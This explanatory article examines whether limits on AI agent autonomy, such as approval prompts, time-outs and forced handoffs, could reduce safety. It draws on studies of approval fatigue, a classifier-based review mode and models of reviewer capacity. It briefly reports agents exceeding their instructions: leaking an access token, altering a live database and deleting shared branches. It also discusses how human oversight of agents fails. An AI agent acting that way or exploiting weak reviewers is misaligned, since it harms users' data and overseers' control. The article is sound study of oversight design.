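# Ways that caps on AI agent autonomy could backfire

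## What an autonomy cap is and what counts as backfiring

An autonomy cap is a rule that limits how long, how far or for how many steps an AI agent may work before a person must review the work or take it over. Software companies build caps into coding assistants, and researchers and lawmakers who want people to keep control of AI systems have asked for related measures. Caps are meant to improve safety, because an agent that must stop often has less opportunity to do damage unseen. Critics answer that caps also change what people do. Reviewers may stop reading the requests they approve. A forced stop may lose information that the next worker needs, users may move to tools with fewer safeguards, and an institution may feel safe because its limit is short, even as the agents under it grow more capable. If any of these four claims is right, a cap can leave people less safe than no cap at all,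 which is a more serious problem than being slow or annoying.

### Agents, context windows and compaction

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, defines an agent in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as a large language model that uses tools in a loop. A language model alone only produces text, but the software around an agent treats some of that text as commands to open a file, run a program, search the web or send a message. The result of each command goes back to the model, which produces the next command, and the loop continues until the task ends or something stops it. A single request to reorganise a program's login code can lead to dozens of file edits and commands, each of which a person might check.

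The context window is the amount of text that a model can take into account at one time. On a long task, the instructions, files and command results eventually exceed it. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the history so far and continues in a fresh window that starts from the summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the summary keeps design decisions, unsolved faults and implementation details, and leaves out redundant output. The new window also includes the five files that the agent opened most recently. Anthropic warns that too aggressive a summary can drop a detail "whose importance only becomes apparent later". This can happen without any cap, but a cap can add stops at which a similar loss may occur.

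### Three forms of cap

The most familiar form is the approval checkpoint, where the agent must stop until a person approves, corrects or rejects its proposed action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent can read files freely but stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found approval checkpoints in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined as of April 2026.

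In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, for reasons given in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Users on those plans can still choose Manual mode, which remains the default on the Enterprise plan.

When an agent reaches a limit on running time or steps, it stops even if the work is unfinished, and a person, a new session or another agent has to take over. This transfer is a forced handoff. Users of the code-hosting platform GitHub can assign reported faults to an agent called Copilot. According to GitHub's troubleshooting guide, a Copilot session that remains stuck on the GitHub Actions service times out after an hour, and the user can retry by withdrawing the task and assigning it again. The one-hour limit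 applies only to stuck sessions. Claude Code's auto mode limits the number of blocked actions instead of the running time. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent stops and a person takes over the decisions after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in one session. If no person is present, the program ends.

A cap on task length restricts the size of a job before work begins. For example, an organisation might let agents take on only tasks that a skilled person would finish in an hour. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* describes a related limit in a current product, the Copilot agent, which can reach only the repository, or code store, it is working in. The agent prepares its changes on a separate branch, a parallel version of the code, and a person decides whether they should become a pull request, the formal proposal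 to merge them into the project. This limits how far a job extends, but not how many hours it takes.

A time-out limits how long an agent can run, usually called wall-clock time. A cap on task length limits how much work the agent can take on, measured by the hours a human would need to do it. The two are easy to confuse, but an agent may get through several hours of human work in a few minutes of wall-clock time.

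### The case for caps

Agents make mistakes that an attentive person would have stopped. Anthropic's internal log of such cases includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster and another that tried to alter the structure of a live database. In another case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeager models that took initiative their users had not intended. A person who reads a deletion command before it runs can refuse it, which matters because the deleted data may be unrecoverable by the time anyone reads the log.

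Early correction matters even more because later steps build on earlier ones. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) describe cascading errors in multi-step agents, where one inaccuracy leads to the next. Advance testing cannot remove the problem, because developers design agents to choose their own sequences of actions, and nobody can list them all beforehand. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) conclude from this that somebody has to judge an agent's actions while it is running.

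Checking on an agent more often also gives damage less time to build up. Suppose an agent starts leaking data at a random moment and the leak continues until a person next checks. The leak lasts an hour on average if checks happen every two hours, and fifteen minutes if they happen every half hour. This benefit holds as long as the reviewer notices a leak as reliably with sixteen checks in a working day as with four.

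A cap can also limit harm that takes many steps to complete. Mitchell and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that operations that seem safe one by one can combine into something dangerous. The cause might be a misunderstanding, instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page, or a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal of its own. In each case, an agent that must wait for a person to restart it has fewer steps in which to carry out a long plan. This protection is weaker if the agent keeps thorough notes, because a harmful plan can then pass from one session to the next along with the legitimate work. Anthropic recommends notes of this kind, stored outside the context window, to keep long tasks on course. Better notes make handoffs less wasteful, but they also remove some of the protection that interruptions provide.

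In the 2025 paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that write and execute their own code beyond preset constraints. They rank systems on five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Near the top, a multi-step agent chooses among available functions and controls whether to continue, and at the highest level the system creates and runs new code. They conclude that risk rises with the control people cede at each level. They call for wide adoption of such levels, reliable ways for people to override an agent, and methods of verifying that agents stay within their limits. Coding agents routinely write and run code, so under this definition, whether one is fully autonomous depends on the constraints around it, such as a permission prompt.

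The paper considers how autonomy affects each of fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Its argument supports the claim that more autonomy brings more risk, but it gives no incident rate from which to calculate how much a particular cap would help. The paper closes with a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems, which gave them independent information. A user facing an approval prompt often has only the agent's own command to go on.

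The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some policing, migration and border uses.

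The 2025 paper and Article 14 both call for people to be able to intervene, but neither sets a time limit or requires approval of every action. A cap is one way to make intervention possible. Proof that a particular cap backfires would therefore count against that cap without refuting the need for human control.

### When a cap backfires

A cap backfires when total expected harm is higher with the cap than without it. In symbols, let *H* be the harm that results over some period from all the work the cap affects, with serious harms weighted more heavily. The cap backfires if

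E[*H* | cap] > E[*H* | no cap],

where E stands for the average over possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Lost time and lost output do not enter *H* unless they themselves injure somebody. If expected harm is lower with the cap, the cap is protective, however expensive it may be. If the two sides are equal, it has no effect on safety.

In the definition, *H* covers the affected work wherever it ends up, including in other tools. "No cap" means the same setting without this one rule, but with whatever other safeguards people would then have used. Three simple cases, with invented figures, show how much these two details matter.

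Suppose a team's agent completes 100 tasks a month and causes two incidents, but under a cap it completes 50 and causes one. The cap reduces harm, but it also halves output and doesn't make the agent any safer per task. The team could have had the same result by using the agent half as much. If the other 50 tasks still need doing, the harm from doing them counts too. If another tool causes more than one incident on those tasks, the total exceeds two and the cap has backfired.

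If nobody reads an approval prompt, every action that would have gone ahead without it still goes ahead, so the prompt has no effect on harm and only takes a few seconds each time. Rubber-stamping, which means approving a request without examining it, can therefore eliminate a checkpoint's benefit but cannot by itself increase harm. A rubber-stamped checkpoint increases harm only if people drop some other protection because the checkpoint exists. For example, a reviewer who has already clicked "approve" forty times might skip inspecting the finished work.

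The last case is a prompt that irritates users until they switch off all checks. Claude Code has a setting for this, called "dangerously skip permissions". Suppose that without the prompt, every user would have kept an automatic check, with an average harm of 2 units each. With the prompt, users who put up with it average 1 unit, and users who switch everything off average 10. If a share *s* of users switches everything off, the average is 1 + 9*s*, so the cap backfires when *s* is more than one ninth, or about 11% of users.

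The verdict depends on what the prompt is compared with. If users would otherwise have had no check at all, those who switch the prompt off end up at 10 units, as they would have without it, and everyone else is better off. A prompt that drives people to disable everything backfires only if they would otherwise have kept some safeguard.

### The four claims

| Claim | Who changes behaviour | What would have to be true | What would count against it |
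|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent checkpoints make reviewers careless | Reviewer | Attention falls as requests accumulate, and the harm that this lets through outweighs what the extra checkpoints catch | Reviewers catch planted dangerous requests as often late in a session as early, or total harm falls as checkpoints increase |
| Forced handoffs lose information | Agent | Facts that matter for safety go missing at the stop, and the resulting errors outweigh the harm that the stop prevents | Work with forced stops produces no more harmful errors than the same work without them |
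| Limits drive users to less cautious tools | User | Enough users leave the capped setting, and they land somewhere less safe than where they would have been without the cap | Use of uncapped tools does not rise when limits tighten, or those tools prove equally safe |
| Short limits give false reassurance | Institution | Agents do more within the same limit, and people relax other safeguards because the limit is there | Institutions revise limits and add safeguards as agents improve |

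The industry calls the reviewer's difficulty "approval fatigue", meaning that attention declines as approval requests accumulate. In their 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that extended use of AI systems erodes the skills that oversight requires. They still support oversight but object to how companies arrange the human role. They want interfaces that help people follow what an agent is doing, and they want employers to rotate reviewers and keep their skills in practice.

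In the handoff claim, the agent behaves differently because it has less information. Anthropic's list of causes of dangerous actions includes the honest mistake of treating a shared resource as a test copy. A summary that doesn't say which database is live can lead an agent to make that mistake, and so can a hurried note from a person.

Users can leave a capped setting only if a less restricted one is available. The code editor Visual Studio Code has one, an "Autopilot" permission level that lets agents act without checking in at every step (GitHub, 2026). Its existence does not show that caps cause users to switch, since some users would want uninterrupted work anyway.

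The institutional claim depends on the difference between clock time and human working time. Suppose a company lets its agents work for an hour between reviews, and an agent does as much in that hour as a skilled employee would. If later agents do a week's work in an hour, each review covers forty times as much work, even though the written limit is unchanged.

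## Whether repeated approvals make reviewers careless

An approval checkpoint prevents harm only if the person who receives a dangerous request refuses it. Critics of frequent checkpoints argue that the flow of requests wears that ability down. Their argument has four premises:

1. Nearly all requests are harmless, so "approve" is almost always the right answer.
2. People who approve the same kind of request again and again pay less attention to the next one.
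3. Because they pay less attention, they approve dangerous requests that they would otherwise have refused.
4. The habit outlasts the session, so the same people review less well the next day and on other tasks.

A break restores the protection that review provides if reviewers' attention falls only within a session, but if carelessness becomes a lasting habit, each extra checkpoint makes reviewers less reliable at every later one.

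### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company suspects that many users approve by reflex, but it also says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Its own tests support the second explanation. An automated check of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions blocked 0.4% of them, and Anthropic counted those blocks as false alarms.

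Even careful review would produce a high approval rate if dangerous requests were rare. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse only that one and approve 99.9%, while someone who approved every request without reading it would approve 100%.

Real reviewers also refuse harmless requests, perhaps because the agent has chosen a clumsy method, and these refusals hide the difference almost completely. Let *d* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer refuses, and *f* the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses. The approval rate is then

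*A* = 1 − *dc* − (1 − *d*)*f*.

If 0.1% of requests are dangerous and reviewers reject 3% of the safe ones, a reviewer who catches every dangerous request approves 96.9% of all requests, and a reviewer who catches none approves 97.0%. The reported approval rate is consistent with either. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, but a plan can be wrong in many ways unrelated to danger. To measure how many dangerous requests people catch, researchers have to plant some among the requests being reviewed.

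### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In the study behind its decision to make auto mode the default, Anthropic tested whether people would approve a clearly dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed the dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it caused no damage.

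The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Both caught 137, and neither caught 110. The testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so using the two checks together would have stopped 943.

The share of dangerous commands that people caught also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

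Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product, so it stood to benefit if human review looked poor. The day after publication, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed that people who must constantly approve actions will not behave safely. But he pointed out that auto mode had still let 11% of the commands through. He also asked for more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about attacks that plant instructions in material an agent reads.

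The test conditions could have biased the human result in either direction. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read carefully. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas a real dangerous command may look like ordinary work.

The experiment also compares auto mode with a typical tester rather than an attentive one. In an earlier trial, Anthropic found that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The company wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

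Anthropic's data from ordinary use point the same way as the experiment but are harder to interpret. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work from those who did not.

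### How much of the failure is fatigue

"Approval fatigue" covers three problems that call for different remedies. One is tiredness, which builds up during a session and passes with rest. Another is that rare events are hard to notice, even for a fresh reviewer. There may also be a lasting change in the reviewer, who either forms a habit of approving or loses the skill needed to judge. Only a lasting change would mean that checkpoints train people to be careless. Anthropic tested each person once, so it did not measure lasting change.

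Tiredness explains few of the misses. Even early in their sessions, testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Had they kept up that rate, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143, so the decline over the session accounts for about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. Repetition could have a larger effect than this, since the testers may have brought a habit of approving commands from their ordinary work.

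Part of the decline may come from which testers reached the later prompts, rather than from anyone paying less attention. Suppose half the testers read carefully and catch 29% of dangerous commands, while the other half click quickly and catch 5%, and neither group ever changes. Early in the sessions, the average is 17%. If only the fast clickers get through more than 50 prompts, the late rate is 5%. These invented figures reproduce Anthropic's result without anybody getting tired. To rule this out, the organisers would have to randomly assign testers to see the dangerous command after five prompts or after fifty, and keep everyone working until then. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor did so.

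A reviewer may also fail because the prompt gives too little information to judge the action. Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in production systems show a raw command on a single line, which a technical user can assess but a non-technical user typically cannot. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and file systems, counts 31 in which an uninformative prompt contributed to the problem. The command "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains, and even an alert expert can't tell from that line what the code does. Reducing the number of prompts would not help in such cases, because reviewers need more information in the prompt itself.

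Unreadable text is a less likely explanation for Anthropic's result, because the company chose clearly dangerous commands, though some testers may have found the danger less clear. A reviewer who stops 5% of dangerous commands still stops more than no reviewer would. The experiment shows that this kind of checkpoint is a weak safeguard, but not that it increases harm.

### Habituation to security warnings

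Research on computer warnings gives better evidence that repetition itself lowers attention. Psychologists use the term habituation for a response that weakens as a stimulus is repeated. According to *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), a person forms a mental model of a warning when they first see it. When a later warning matches the model, the person relies on the model and looks less closely at the screen.

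In the first of two experiments, researchers tracked the eye movements and brain activity of participants viewing security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell over the week, although it partly recovered from one day to the next.

The other experiment ran for three weeks outside the laboratory. Participants installed apps on their mobile devices and saw privacy warnings about the permissions the apps requested. As the weeks passed, they heeded the warnings much less often. A second group saw warnings whose appearance kept changing, for example with a red background, a symbol or movement. This group's adherence fell far more slowly and was still high at the end. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018), a summary from the researchers' university, puts the benefit of varied warnings at 20 percent.

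Some of the decline therefore outlasts a session. But a change of colour or movement preserved much of the users' attention, so they could evidently still respond to warnings but had formed a habit of ignoring ones that looked familiar.

Vance and colleagues review earlier experiments that help with the question of who stays longest. In 2013 Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people a message repeatedly in quick succession, then changed its contents, and only 14% recognised the change immediately. The following year they varied how often people saw the message and found that more frequent exposure cut the share who noticed to a third. Because the experimenters set the frequency, differences in how quickly people click cannot easily explain that result. The drop is about as steep as the one in Anthropic's experiment, which makes it more plausible that individual testers there became less attentive.

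Vance and colleagues object that laboratory studies of this kind show people far more warnings than they would see in normal life. This objection is weaker for coding agents, because Anthropic says their users may face hundreds of approval prompts a day.

The review also describes how a habit formed on harmless requests can carry over to dangerous ones. In 2009, Sunshine and colleagues observed that people remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk had changed.

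### Why rare dangers escape fresh reviewers

A reviewer can be alert and still miss a danger because it is rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool in cluttered displays of overlapping photographs. The less often a tool appeared, the more likely people were to miss it when it did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, drawing on this and later experiments, reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in a tenth of displays or fewer.

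Experts are susceptible too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) studied breast cancer screening at an urban hospital in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 100 test cases, half of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough to keep cancer at about 1% of all cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours, so that half the cases they saw had cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers.

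The long session produced fewer misses, so tiredness cannot explain this difference. Poor visibility cannot fully explain it either, because all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in daily work. The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, since the radiologists knew that the later session was a study. Evans and colleagues reply that the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real.

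Reviewers may miss rare problems because people demand stronger evidence before they report something they seldom see, and stop looking for it sooner. This is sensible when misses and false alarms do about equal harm. It is a poor rule when a mistaken approval can lose a database, which is far worse than the minute wasted by a needless refusal.

Dangerous commands may be rarer than anything the radiologists saw. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, or 0.1%, it falls in that lower range. Each harmless request that a cap adds further reduces the share of requests that are dangerous.

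The effect is also hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as "particularly stubborn" and cites studies of trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Neither slowing people down nor having them search in pairs helped. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, improved detection, but they also produced more false alarms. Some misses are hasty responses, which observers can fix if they are allowed to change their last answer. Reviewers can't do this if an agent's command runs as soon as they click "approve".

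Rarity and inattention may be harder to separate than these experiments suggest. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare targets. But a reviewer's mind can wander in the first ten minutes of a dull task, well before the reviewer is tired.

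All of this research concerns pictures, where part of the difficulty is finding the target. A permission prompt shows the reader the whole command, so the miss rates do not directly apply. Anthropic did not vary how common the dangerous commands were, so its experiment cannot show how much their rarity mattered.

### What practitioners say they do

On the evidence so far, reviewers may be skimming harmless requests, such as file reads, to save their attention for risky ones, such as deletions, which would be a good use of their time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. It reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request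 is unexpected.

Their answers about requests in general were less reassuring. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee said they "stopped caring" after a run of similar requests. Another had grown more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

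Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a command that should have stood out, which is evidence against the defence. But Salerno and colleagues also found that 30.8% of respondents are more careful at work than on personal projects, and that three interviewees pay less attention when the agent runs in a controlled environment. The testers may have correctly judged that nothing they approved in the experiment could hurt anyone.

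Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The participants explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped, but requiring approval for each action still blocked more overreach than rules they had written in advance.

A survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) shows that people who review code carefully can still be careless about approving an agent's actions. Of the developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference is small enough to be chance. This looks more like a habit specific to approval prompts than a general decline in judgement, although a one-time survey cannot show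 how anyone has changed.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line displays of what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives the reviewer something concrete to check, but these developers might be more careful for other reasons.

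### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

In their 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent does lasting damage to the reviewer, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". To judge an agent's actions, people have to know what is going on, think critically and understand the work, and they keep these abilities by using them. An agent takes over the work that would exercise them and leaves its user to approve a long series of routine steps, which encourages quick, automatic decisions. The better the agent becomes, the less prepared its user is for the rare moment when somebody must step in. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

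Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that the damage compounds. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and use it to train the next model. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training would favour confident, oversimplified summaries, which would weaken later reviews further.

Mitchell and colleagues report no new experiment, and the studies they cite support some parts of their argument better than others. The evidence that people lose skills they no longer practise comes from several fields. For coding agents, they cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. That research documents shortcuts, but not a decline over time. They also cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays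 with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues call this initial evidence, and it concerns writing with AI, not checking what an agent is about to do.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, they reply, whereas an agent follows a plan with many steps and takes actions that the user must authorise. They add that agents are changing too fast for users to catch up. These are reasons to expect adaptation to be hard, but finding out whether it happens requires measurement. Usage records from millions of Claude Code sessions, which Wu and colleagues cite, suggest that users do adapt to some extent. Experienced users allow automatic approval more often than newcomers, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They may have shifted their attention from the approval prompts to moments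 they choose themselves.

Another weakness of the claim as an argument against caps is that it combines the effects of using an agent with those of approving its requests. A programmer who leaves all the coding to an agent loses practice whether the agent asks for approval two hundred times a day or never. Without a cap, the agent would do more of the work unaided, so by Bainbridge's reasoning the programmer would lose more skill. To detect the decline, Mitchell and colleagues propose that employers plant known errors in agents' output and give reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining.

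Researchers could test whether approval prompts do lasting damage by randomly assigning programmers to two groups that use the same agent for several weeks. The agent would ask one group to approve every command and the other to approve only the risky ones. After a few days' rest, everyone would face the same dangerous request in an unfamiliar format. If a smaller share of the first group caught it, the prompts would have made those reviewers less careful even after rest. Vance and colleagues' three-week study of app warnings comes closest to this test, and it found that habituation was weaker when the warnings kept changing their appearance.

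## When adding checkpoints lowers safety

Even a careless reviewer refuses some dangerous requests, so adding checkpoints lowers safety only if it makes reviewers miss more dangerous requests at the existing checkpoints than they catch at the new ones. This can happen when reviewing harmless requests leaves them with too little attention for a dangerous one.

### A model of the tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, puts this idea into a formula. If a person has already reviewed *ℓ* requests, the chance that they catch the next dangerous one is

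*r*(*ℓ*) = max(*r*_min, 1 − slope × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

The reviewer catches everything in their first *C* reviews, where *C* is their capacity. Each review after that lowers the catch rate by the slope, until the rate reaches a floor, *r*_min.

Turan, an independent researcher, applied the formula to 125 coding-agent actions, most of them hard to judge. A program gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. A dangerous action got through if it scored below the threshold or the reviewer missed it. With a capacity of 25, the best threshold sent 64% of actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. With a capacity of 50, the best threshold sent 72% for review and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when every action was sent.

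These results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. The reviewer was simulated, and if it had never tired, full review would have come out best. There is some field evidence that scrutiny declines, though it does not establish the shape of the curve. Yu (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found that 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code approved 30.1% of it early on and 36.8% later, while writing fewer comments.

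### A worked example

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, and dangerous actions are spread evenly through whatever the person reviews. Let *C* = 25, slope = 0.02 and *r*_min = 0.2. If the person reviews all 200 actions, they catch every dangerous action among the first 26, an average of 59% among the next 40, and 20% among the remaining 134. Overall, they catch about 38%.

Now suppose a filter picks out 40 actions for review, including 90% of the dangerous ones. The reviewer stays alert for most of this shorter queue and catches about 95% of the dangerous actions in it, or about 85% of the day's total. If a stricter filter sends only 10 actions, including 30% of the dangerous ones, the reviewer stays alert throughout and catches every dangerous action in the queue. But that is only 30% of the day's total, which is worse than reviewing everything.

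Reviewing fewer actions does not help by itself. If the software picked 40 actions at random, they would include only a fifth of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer would catch about 19% of all dangerous actions, half as many as under full review. To beat full review, the 40 actions have to include more than about 40% of the dangerous ones.

The formula also shows when a single extra checkpoint does harm. Suppose the reviewer already faces a queue of more than 65 requests, of which a share *p* is dangerous, and a new request joins at the front. The new request is dangerous with probability *q*, and the reviewer, who is still fresh, will catch it if it is. But every other request moves back one place, when the reviewer may be slightly more tired. Over the whole queue, this lowers the expected number of catches by *p* × (1 − 0.2), or 0.8*p*. The extra checkpoint therefore does net harm if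 *q* is less than 0.8*p*, meaning that the new request is less than 80% as likely to be dangerous as each of the others. A new request at the end of the day delays nothing, so it can only add catches.

The tired reviewer of 200 actions still catches 38% of the dangerous ones, all of which would go ahead without review. In this model, a rule requiring approval of every action backfires only if it replaces something better, such as a good filter.

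A good filter may not be available. On Turan's difficult set of actions, the scoring program could catch every dangerous action only by also sending nearly all the safe ones to the reviewer. People may also disagree about what a filter should look for. As a stand-in for human reviewers, Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles. It labeled 87 of the 125 actions safe in the pragmatic role, but only 45 in the cautious role.

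### When the reviewer starts out poor

The formula assumes a reviewer who is perfect when fresh, which Turan calls optimistic. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' catch rate started at about 17% and ended at about 5%. One can test how much this assumption matters by keeping the same capacity but letting the catch rate fall steadily from 17% to 5% over the same 40 reviews.

| What the person reviews | Caught by a reviewer who starts at 100% | Caught by a reviewer who starts at 17% |
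|---|---|---|
| All 200 actions | 38% | 8% |
| 40 actions chosen at random | 19% | 3% |
| 40 actions, including 90% of the dangerous ones | 85% | 15% |
| 10 actions, including 30% of the dangerous ones | 30% | 5% |

Full review still does worse than the good filter, but both miss most of the dangerous actions. With the filter, the reviewer catches 14.6% of the day's dangerous actions. If the reviewer never tired, that would rise to 15.3%. If the reviewer did tire at the same relative rate, but caught 50% when fresh instead of 17%, it would rise to about 43%. Clearer prompts or better training could therefore help this reviewer far more than rest.

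If the reviewer who starts out catching 17% of dangerous actions never tired, reviewing all 200 actions would catch 17% of the dangerous ones, slightly more than reviewing only what the filter selects. The case against full review therefore depends on the catch rate falling as the reviewer tires, even though the starting rate has more effect on how many dangerous actions get through.

### An experiment in which more checks helped

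Extra checks can also make up for the time they take. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) compared one check at the end of a task with several checks along the way. Before the main experiment, they watched eight people supervise agents and found that most followed the same routine. They first checked whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first wrong one, corrected it, and waited while the agent redid everything after it.

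The researchers built a model that places checks to minimise the expected time this routine takes. Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability *p* and a check comes after *k* steps. The chance that the first error is at step *m* is *p*^(*m*−1) × (1 − *p*). The user must then inspect *m* steps and correct the mistake, and the agent must redo *k* − *m* + 1 steps. The model adds up the time these tasks take, weighted by their probabilities, and the time for the check itself and the rest of the task. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the shortest expected time.

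In the shopping task, for example, each of the eight steps took the agent 20 seconds to redo. If the first step was wrong and the user checked only at the end, the redo took 160 seconds. A check after the second step would have cut that to 40 seconds. Checks matter here because errors are common. The researchers assumed the agent got each step right 87.5% of the time, so it would get all eight right only about a third of the time.

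Forty-eight people then supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. With intermediate checks, the average completion time fell by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut completion time by about 29% when the error came early, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Each check was also 38% faster on average, because users had fewer steps to consider.

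The study is good evidence that stopping an agent more often need not make supervision worse. But it optimised for time and did not test protection from rare, severe harm. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so people had good reason to look for one, and a session lasted only about 15 minutes. The model also assumes that users recognise a wrong result when they check it, but in the preliminary study, participants failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials.

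A model that counts only time can imply that a very important check should be skipped. Suppose an action goes wrong once in 1,000 times. If redoing it takes ten minutes, a check that always catches the error saves 0.6 seconds on average, less than it takes to read the prompt. If the same error destroys data that takes 80 hours to rebuild, the check saves 288 seconds on average. Even a reviewer who catches only 17% of such errors saves about 49 seconds. Zhou and colleagues suggest extending the model to cover money and risk, and adding mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent appears to be.

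### Plans and single actions

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. This shows that people who approve nearly every command will still reject things when they have a decision they can judge, though the rates do not measure how many dangers people catch.

A plan lets users compare what the agent intends with what they wanted, which they know better than anyone. Such misunderstandings are also the most common reason people step in. In the developer survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervene when an agent misunderstands the task or heads in the wrong direction, compared with 34% who do so when it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Asked where they want an agent to check in, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions.

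Plan review also happens at the stage where Zhou and colleagues found the largest savings. They propose that agents show users a structured plan before starting, because early errors often come from poorly communicated goals. One plan review could replace many prompts for routine steps, leaving users more attention for the few steps that need it.

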